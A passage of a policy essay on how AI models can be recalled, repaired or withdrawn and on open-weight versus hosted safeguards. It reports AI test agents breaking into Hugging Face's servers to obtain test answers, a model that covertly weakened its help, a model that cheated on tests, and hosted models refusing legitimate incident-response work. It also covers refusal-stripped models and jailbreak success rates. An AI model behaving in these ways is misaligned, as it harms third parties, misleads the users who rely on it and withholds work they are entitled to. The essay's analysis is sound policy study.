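Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2 in April 2024, and Microsoft tried to recall it within hours by deleting it from GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft's policies require a Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). Android Authority reported that the researchers apologised and said they had "accidentally missed" a required test of whether the model produced toxic text.

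By then several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to the same two sites. 404 Media concluded that Microsoft could effectively never remove it from the internet. The cloud company OctoAI had also started hosting WizardLM-2 almost as soon as it came out. It kept hosting the model after learning of the withdrawal, offered readers a link to try it, and published its own toxicity tests.

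Microsoft took its model down within hours of release, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after more than three days, but only Anthropic's withdrawal was complete. Attackers can use a hosted model for as long as it stays online. Anyone who saved a copy of released weights before they were taken down can undo the recall by sharing it, however quickly the publisher acted.

But this case is weak evidence of how far a company could get if it pursued every copy. The researchers had skipped a test, which they said they were completing, and had not found that the model was dangerous. Microsoft may therefore have seen little reason to chase the remaining copies, though OctoAI, at least, was easy to identify.

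### Removals from Hugging Face

Hugging Face can remove a model that a third party has altered, even if the original developer does nothing. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Models altered so that they no longer refuse requests are harder to classify, because people also use them for legitimate work.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The uploader had stripped the model's refusals and explicitly advertised it for offensive cyber work. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in Transformer, that many similar models were still on the site. The same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, although users had to accept conditions before downloading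 it. In the uploader's own tests, that version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders also advertised models for cyber attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were probably not meant for crime, but even a narrow reading of the policy seems to cover models that their uploaders market for attacks. Those models seem to have stayed up more because enforcement was patchy than because the cases were hard to judge.

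In November, Hugging Face acted against a clearer threat when it disabled five models that carried malicious software, including a hidden program that could give an attacker control of a Windows computer. A security researcher had found them by scanning all of the site's roughly 3.27 million public model repositories. Users had already downloaded the five models 2,428 times, and a copy of one was still available on another platform, Ollama, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*.

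People who downloaded those five models were the intended victims, so they have good reason to delete them once they hear the news. A warning can therefore get rid of many of the copies that the removal did not reach. It would not stop someone who downloaded an altered GLM-5.3 to attack other people's computers.

### When a recall can work

A recall works best when one company runs the model. It may also work when only a few people have copies and the developer knows who they are. Anthropic almost completely met the first condition, since the only other places it named where customers could reach the model were three large cloud companies. This is why a letter to a single company "effectively withdrew a technology globally", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* puts it.

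| Model | How long it was available before withdrawal | Who could act | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Just over three days | Anthropic and its cloud partners | Answers that users had saved |
| Updated GPT-4o | About four days for most users | OpenAI | Conversations that users had saved |
| LLaMA | Public from about 3 March 2023. Meta sent GitHub a notice on 20 March. | Each website, for its own copies | Copies on people's own disks, which BitTorrent users could keep sharing |
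| WizardLM-2 | A few hours | Microsoft, for its own uploads, and each later host | New uploads to GitHub and Hugging Face, and OctoAI's service |
| GLM-5.3 altered for cyber attacks | Unknown | Hugging Face, for its own site | The original GLM-5.3 and other altered versions |

Removing weights from a popular platform can still reduce misuse. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the altered models to everyone. Someone who would click a download button might not bother to look for the same file elsewhere or learn to alter the original. No figures are available for how many people give up after a removal, so any estimate of this effect is a guess.

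The benefit of removing altered copies from platforms should also depend on how much it costs to make another. In the earlier example, removing a model's refusals cost 10 cents for each of 1,000 users. If platform removals cut the audience for each altered copy to ten people, the cost would rise to $10 per user, which would discourage very few attackers. But if the developer had filtered the training data so thoroughly that restoring the dangerous ability cost $100,000, the same removals would raise the cost per user from $100 to $10,000. Platforms can therefore do much more about models that are expensive to alter than about models whose refusals can be removed in ten minutes.

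Removals may also work better for very large models. A file of more than a terabyte is slow to share, and most people who use such a model depend on companies that run it. A developer or government could ask those companies to stop. Private copies would remain, but fewer people could run the model cheaply.

### Stolen weights

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 was complete only if nobody else had the weights. If someone had stolen a copy before 12 June, the thief could have kept running it, without the new classifier, after Anthropic cut off its customers.

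Theft can be more dangerous than a planned release of the same model. A company that plans to publish weights can prepare for people to remove the model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the company plans to host the model instead, it may leave dangerous abilities in place because it expects the safeguards on its servers to control them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so anyone who stole Fable 5 and removed its refusals would have the cyber abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners.

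A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not know about the theft. If it finds out, it may have a better chance of recovering the weights than the publisher of an open model, because a government or criminal group might keep such a valuable copy to itself. Police could seize the thief's machine, but they could not be sure that it held the only copy. LLaMA went from restricted release to public download in about a week, and the same could happen to a stolen model if anyone with access shared it.

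If a hosted model's weights were stolen, the developer's repairs would still protect against people who could reach the model only through its servers. The loss of protection would depend on who had the stolen copy and how widely they shared it. Keeping the weights secret is therefore part of keeping a model repairable. Each partner or customer that holds a copy gives thieves another place to steal one.

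## What changeable safeguards cost legitimate users

A developer's control over its hosted model has drawbacks for honest users. A filter that blocks attackers also blocks some of the people defending against them, and a developer that monitors for misuse has to store conversations its customers may want to keep private. Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, which is one reason so many companies defend such models.

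### Blocked during an attack

On 9 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability began breaking into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find the answers to the test. When the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind it. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions, and it wanted to use language models to reconstruct the sequence of events and separate real damage from decoys.

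According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the investigators first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The work required sending large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. They say that analysing the incident log with AI took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in the log left the company's systems.

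*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, based on Hugging Face's second report. The models "refused a large part of that work", so they presumably did some of it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* that his own team had recently had a similar experience.

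Even a low average refusal rate, such as the 0.05% in the trial of Anthropic's redesigned filters, can hide a filter that constantly blocks one profession. Such a filter might block incident investigators, for example, because nearly everything they handle looks like an attack.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that defenders cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts during an incident. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Delangue's business depends on open models and that he had already opposed restrictions on them. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson in its report. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

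Developers have good reason not to take a user's word. In recent breaches, attackers deceived models by presenting the work as defensive, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. In the article, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, says AI companies should control who gets which abilities instead of refusing everyone or removing the safeguards.

### Would vetted access have solved the problem?

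OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack, and OpenAI (2026) invited other defenders to apply. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has a Defense Access tier for incident response and malware analysis, the work that Hugging Face was trying to do. Applicants must give Anthropic details to verify their identity, describe their security work, and attest to their own security controls.

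Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation, which Hugging Face could easily have shown. But three hours is a long time during a live intrusion, and a company might wait longer if it applied over a weekend, when much of this attack took place.

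Filters can still block approved users. Anthropic (2026) told one of them that a request within the scope of an approval might trigger a false alarm, which the user could report through a form for staff to review. These reports help improve the filters, but an investigator with an intruder in the network may not have time to wait for a reply. Approval in July also might not have covered Fable 5, since what seems to be an older Anthropic help page lists only Opus and Sonnet models as covered by the programme.

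If Hugging Face had been approved for vetted access before the attack, it would probably have met far fewer refusals. It would still have had to send the log to another company and let that company store it, because Anthropic's programme requires data retention. A local model solved this privacy problem as well as the refusals.

### Changes that users can't see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that, unlike a refusal, gave users no sign that it had acted. It made the model's help less effective when it identified requests aimed at developing advanced language models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a model, but Willison (2026) describes the policy as "tucked away" there.

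*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The company reversed course the day after launch, apologising and saying it would make the safeguard visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that users would learn when the company rejected or downgraded their requests.

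Hidden limits are especially harmful to research. A researcher comparing Fable 5 with another model on AI development tasks could have recorded deliberately weakened answers as the best Fable 5 could do. A programmer could have spent days searching their own code for the cause of a problem that a hidden limit had created.

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a better example than Fable 5 of a sudden change to a model people were already using, because Fable 5 had this limit from launch.

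Dated versions and notice periods protect businesses that use OpenAI's API from some of these changes, but OpenAI can still change the filters around a dated version. A researcher who repeats an experiment on the same version a few months later may get more refusals, and may not know whether the filter changed or the original result was a fluke. With downloaded weights, the researcher can rerun the experiment on the same file.

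Advance notice of every filter change would also help attackers, who could hurry to use a bypass before it closed. Even ordinary refusals help them learn which attempts fail. These are good reasons for a developer to keep the details of a repair secret, but much weaker reasons to hide from honest users that they are getting a worse answer. A developer could also publish the date of each filter change afterwards, without describing the bypass, so that researchers would know when to be careful about comparing old results with new ones.

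### Stored conversations

Monitoring depends on stored conversations, but customers with zero data retention do not let the provider keep theirs. In 2026, Anthropic made exceptions to zero data retention for some of its most capable services. It required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and made retention a condition of vetted access for cybersecurity.

The application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, states that organisations with zero retention are not currently eligible. The older help page gives a workaround, which is to set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. A hospital could then keep its patient records out of that workspace, but its security team would have to put the logs of any attack into it, and those logs may contain passwords or details of weaknesses in the network.

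Vetting adds information about the customers themselves. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks run on their customers. Banks establish what normal activity looks like so they can spot unusual activity, and they look more closely at customers they consider risky. He is unsure whether Anthropic is concerned about safety or wants to avoid liability when somebody uses its models in a breach.

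A filter that stores nothing would be less intrusive, but a developer that discovers a bypass weeks late needs old conversations to find out who used it and what the model gave them. Thirty days of records would help, but would leave out much of a project spread over a year.

### One decision for every user

In June, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone in response to a single government letter. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #4*, called the episode a fiasco that angered allies and raised doubts about the reliability of American AI. He said that even the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos as a result. According to Forlini, the government had also initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its cyber safeguards.

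The following month, companies from across the technology industry published an open letter in favour of open weights. It had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). PPC Land reported 77 a few days later, and Microsoft, which hosts the letter, closed the list after more than 270 had signed. The signatories include OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which all sell access to closed models.

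The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Such models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and customers can become locked into one provider. The signatories accept that developers cannot control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders should therefore have models as capable as those attackers use, and that many teams should be able to look for weaknesses. Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia.

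Andrew Ng had made a sharper version of this case a few days earlier in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026). He observed that a closed model had attacked Hugging Face, other closed models had refused to help with the defence, and an open model had helped instead. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. But he compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend mostly on how people use it, and accuses some AI companies of stoking fear to win regulations that would hold back their open competitors.

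The incident supports Ng's claim that safeguards can harm defenders. It is much weaker evidence that safeguards fail to stop attackers, because OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. GLM-5.2 was useful to the investigators partly because it rarely refuses security work, which also makes it useful to intruders.

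Dario Amodei answered the letter in a post for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that open-weight models increase competition in some areas and give customers more control. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not make anyone safer, because those businesses are unlikely to launch attacks. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale copying of American models through their outputs.

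He mainly disagreed with the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. He also doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and wanted testing to settle such questions.

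Testing before release can measure what a model can do, but it would be harder to tell from those tests whether attackers or defenders will gain more once everyone has the model. The answer may well differ between computer security and biology, because a company can fix a software flaw within days of hearing about it, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. Amodei's post does not address the letter's point about single points of failure. Customers can partly protect themselves by keeping an open-weight model in reserve, as Hugging Face recommends for security teams, if a somewhat weaker model will do.

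### Can open inspection replace central repair?

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. They argue that such software has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy, and that the same may be true of AI. Open-source software supports most of the internet, even though nobody can force every user to install a fix. If the comparison holds, a publisher of weights has less need to be able to repair every copy.

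The July attack shows why software fixes can spread without central control. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. OpenAI reported the flaw, and JFrog fixed it. Companies that run Artifactory have good reason to install the fix because the flaw could let intruders into their networks.

If outside researchers publish a version of an open-weight model that corrects a flaw in its refusals, someone who wants to make a toxin will keep the old version, because it gives the answer that the fix would block. The people at risk are strangers who have no say in which version that person runs.

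Inspection works well when the person who holds the copy is also the person in danger. In *Hugging Face malware scan shows the power of looking inside*, Linford (2026) argues for openness using the case of five models on Hugging Face that carried malicious software. The researcher who found them could scan the whole site because its repositories were public, and the work produced a free scanner that users have good reason to run. Inspection was also easier because the malicious code was in the models' templates, the readable text that lays out a conversation for the model. Weights are much harder to inspect, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code.

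Inspecting open-weight models can still improve safeguards for future models, including hosted ones. Several proposed defences for filters and released weights came from experiments on open-weight models. Those defences can protect a new release from the start, and honest users of an old one may adopt them too.

The two kinds of flaw overlap somewhat. Criminals can use an unpatched computer to attack other people, and its owner may not care enough to fix it. But a software maker can often reach careless owners with warnings or automatic updates. Neither would work on someone who deliberately chose the unrepaired model.

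## How open-weight rivals limit what hosted safeguards protect

When hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators in July 2026, the investigators turned to an open-weight model. Attackers can do the same, so some argue that repairing a hosted model achieves little once an equally capable open-weight model exists. The argument has three premises: blocked attackers can switch, the alternative is good enough for their task, and switching takes little effort. If all three hold, a better filter only moves misuse to another model.

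The premises can hold for one attacker and fail for another. In tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 added nothing for an attacker who already had the open-weight Qwen3-235B, so stronger safeguards on GPT-5 would have made no difference to them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did help that attacker, and attackers with weaker models gained more from GPT-5.

### Models that don't refuse

SaferAI's comparison is the clearest evidence that attackers blocked by one model can turn to another. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use work has both peaceful and harmful applications), while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. An attacker whom Opus refused could have taken the same request to GLM-5.2 without needing to bypass any safeguards.

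The refusals measure willingness rather than skill. SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks, but a cyber benchmark was unfinished, so the comparison with Opus must rest partly on other evidence.

Z.ai's next model had weak safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

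Attackers can also switch to a hosted model with weaker protection, such as Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's tests. Even if nobody published weights and one company had good safeguards, attackers could still use these alternatives until the other companies repaired theirs.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in score was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months, so these figures show no sign that open models were catching up overall.

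A more recent estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), covers models up to December. It uses a different general index and counts the days between each open-weight release and the release of the first public closed model to score as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

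Raschka also gives a 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, because that count keeps rising until a better open-weight model appears. The 64-day figure is more relevant here, since it measures how long an attacker would have had to wait for downloadable weights at that level.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag on cyber tasks in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

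#### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2. In a preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 at cyber attacks but well below the best US models, which the two institutes tested with safeguards off.

ExploitBench tests how well a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

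The other test, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable closed models. The network had no active defenders, so one success shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, badly protected system on its own.

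The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's own cyber index to estimate the lag for GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

#### What an average hides

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
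| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Not named | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release |

Measurements differ on whether open-weight models are further behind on cyber tasks or overall. Epoch's figures show a longer lag on cyber tasks than overall. The US institute CAISI (2026) found the opposite for GLM-5.2, judging it similar to a December 2025 model overall but to a February 2026 model on cyber tasks. Epoch and CAISI used different tasks and some different models, so both could be right.

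The figures also depend on who does the testing. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI wrote its own software test, which reduced the risk that a model had seen the answers in training, and found GLM-5.2 significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

The table has no figures for biology, where hosted safeguards have improved most. An open-weight model could be close to the best hosted models in general but far behind on dangerous biology if its developer had filtered the training data thoroughly. A four-month average would then greatly understate what the hosted models' safeguards protect.

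### When an older ability is enough

Whether an open-weight model is a good enough alternative to a hosted one depends on how difficult the task is, and the answer changes as open models improve. Someone who wants a convincing scam letter doesn't need this year's best model, but an attacker trying to break into a well-defended network may need a better model than any that can be downloaded.

*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security company Irregular, put the model's overall cyber ability in a similar range to that of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, though with lower reliability. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a set that required long, multi-step attacks. It often completed an early stage but failed to carry its progress through the rest. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that by October Irregular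 had tested its successor, GLM-5.3, and recorded successes in multistage attacks.

The lag can also be measured by the length of task a model can complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. Since 2024, the length of task that the best models can complete in half of their attempts has doubled every 5.7 months. Open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months too, so they should manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

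Attackers can make up some of this difference by letting the model work for longer. In the same study, GPT-5.3 Codex's result rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers allowed it five times as many tokens. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, attackers could take advantage of the models' lower price to run them for longer and make up part of the lag.

### The cost of switching, and who stays

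Using an open-weight model can be much cheaper than using a hosted one. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running a very large model privately can cost far more. An attacker who switches models also has to connect the new one to their tools and learn its weaknesses. Hugging Face's investigators did this during an incident, but few teams know open models as well as they do.

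Some attackers still use hosted models with strong safeguards, so switching away from them is not always worthwhile. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application returned to Claude after being banned, even though the platform had a competitor's model to fall back on. This suggests that Claude offered something the alternatives did not, although the platform's users may not have been malicious.

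The espionage campaign of 2025 is weaker evidence that attackers prefer hosted models. Claude was doing most of what the operators asked, so they had little reason to switch to another model until Anthropic banned them. Someone who used both a hosted model and one on an internal network, as the developer of the radar-jamming software did, may move more of the work to the internal model.

Developers see only the people who stay or come back. Anthropic's published cases also run only to August 2026, the month GLM-5.3 came out, so we can learn little from them about what attackers have chosen since. The cases show that some attackers don't switch as soon as an alternative exists, but we can't use them to determine what share do.

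### The adaptation buffer

Even if every attacker eventually switches, defenders can use the delay. The adaptation buffer is the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when malicious actors can use it cheaply. AISI calls much the same thing "preparation time".

The buffer, which is the time defenders have to prepare, can be shorter than the lag between a hosted model's release and the arrival of an open-weight model that matches it. Suppose a company releases a hosted model in January, testers discover that it has a new hacking ability in March, and an open-weight model matches it in May. The lag is four months, but defenders have only two months to prepare. If someone finds an easy jailbreak for the hosted model in April and the developer does not repair it, they have only one month. A developer that keeps its safeguards working can therefore protect the buffer, even though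 it cannot stop the open-weight model from arriving.

#### What four months allows

Four months can be enough to fix software that one organisation controls. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity. According to Anthropic, Mozilla shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148. GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks, did not come out until June.

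Anthropic tried to create a larger buffer by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April. Fasano and colleagues say that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos Preview with similar abilities. GLM-5.3 may be less similar to Mythos Preview than they suggest. If Epoch's lag of 6 to 7 months counts back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model only matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

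#### What it doesn't allow

After a vulnerability is found, somebody has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, largely to protect people who are slow to update. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Dario Amodei argued in his reply to the open-weights letter that biological defences can take years.

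Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model produced working attacks on six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A longer buffer would not solve this, because the problem recurs with every new fix. Mozilla would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

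Defenders may already be using up the time they have before open-weight models match another advance in hosted models. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If an open-weight model matched them four to seven months after the announcement, it would arrive between around 1 April and 1 July 2027. The lag is normally measured from a hosted model's release, so the dates could be earlier.

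In four months, a company could install missing updates, have people watch for intrusions, and turn on protections that AISI had left off, such as a Windows feature that guards stored credentials. These steps are useful, since the simulated network had no security staff, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Four months is probably too short to redesign a large network or replace equipment that no longer receives updates.

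### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The substitution argument also works in the other direction. If attackers already have good alternatives, a new open-weight model may add little to the danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call what a release adds beyond existing tools its marginal risk, and propose six steps for assessing it:

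1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One study that used a framework for assessing marginal risk found that earlier research was mostly too incomplete to establish that risk. The framework is useful because showing that a model will answer a dangerous question is not enough. The model may have added only convenience if the same answer is in a library book.

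GLM-5.3 adds a great deal to what an unskilled attacker can do with a search engine, but probably much less to what that attacker can do with Kimi K3 and a jailbroken Grok 4.5.

Small gains from many releases can also add up, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they tested gpt-oss. Kimi K3 scored eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Three more gains of that size would bring open-weight models to 56%, more than double GLM-5.2's score, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own model added only eight points. Comparing every release with the tools available on one fixed date would show the total gain.

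Companies that host models and publishers of weights can also both use marginal risk as an excuse. A company with weak safeguards on its hosted model can say that attackers would otherwise download an open-weight model, while a publisher of weights can say that attackers would otherwise jailbreak a hosted one. Each may be right that its own model adds little risk, but if both act on this reasoning, attackers keep both options.

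## Legal duties that assume a developer can still change the model

A law can impose duties on both hosts and publishers of weights, even though each can excuse weak safeguards by pointing to the other. The EU and three US states now require some AI developers to monitor a model after its release, report serious incidents, correct faults or withdraw the model, depending on the law. A developer that hosts its model can do all of these things. How far a publisher of weights can comply depends largely on whether the law requires it to attempt these things or to achieve them.

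### Which models the laws cover

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as Llama, can do many kinds of task. A system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, is a product that uses a model. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with the changes.

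The Act's strictest rules for AI systems cover those it classes as high-risk, including some products for hiring, medicine and policing. For models, the strictest rules cover those with systemic risk, meaning their abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that this threshold is under review.

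A common estimate of the computation used in training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

This is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the 10^26 threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A model can therefore be subject to every EU duty for systemic risk and to none of the duties in the state laws.

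The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts publishers of open-weight models from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, so a licence that forbids certain uses, as Meta's does, probably doesn't qualify.

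The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A separate exemption for open-source systems does not apply to high-risk ones. Developers of the most capable open-weight models therefore formally have the same duties as developers of the most capable hosted models.

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly companies that sell products for listed uses, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the product |
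| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of models presumed to be risky above 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | From 1 January 2027 |
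| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same developers as in California | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |

The three state laws follow a common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Under California's law, deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, so the law covers developers that publish weights.

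### Monitoring a model after release

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from customers or other sources, and the effort must be proportionate to the risk. A company that builds a hiring tool on an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers can do this as easily as one that uses a hosted model. If customers run the tool themselves, the company will depend on them for information.

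The publisher of the underlying weights usually has no duty under Article 72, because it did not supply the high-risk product. Someone who downloads a model to plan a crime at home has no such duty either. The Act's rules for users exempt purely personal, non-professional use. The Act leaves criminal law to deal with most of the people a weapons filter is meant to stop.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may arise from the model's use as well as its development. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of open-weight models after release. The Code encourages publishers to concentrate on building in safeguards before release, documenting their models clearly, and warning companies that build on them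 about risks.

A publisher can still do some monitoring by searching Hugging Face for altered copies, following forums where people discuss misuse, paying outsiders to test the model, and asking companies that host it to share what they see. This monitoring would show that thousands of people had downloaded a version with its refusals removed, but not what any of them did with it.

Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk. Under the Code, a developer must protect the model's weights from theft until it publishes them. It makes sense for this duty to end at publication, since anyone can then download the weights, but no other duty replaces it.

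### Reporting serious incidents

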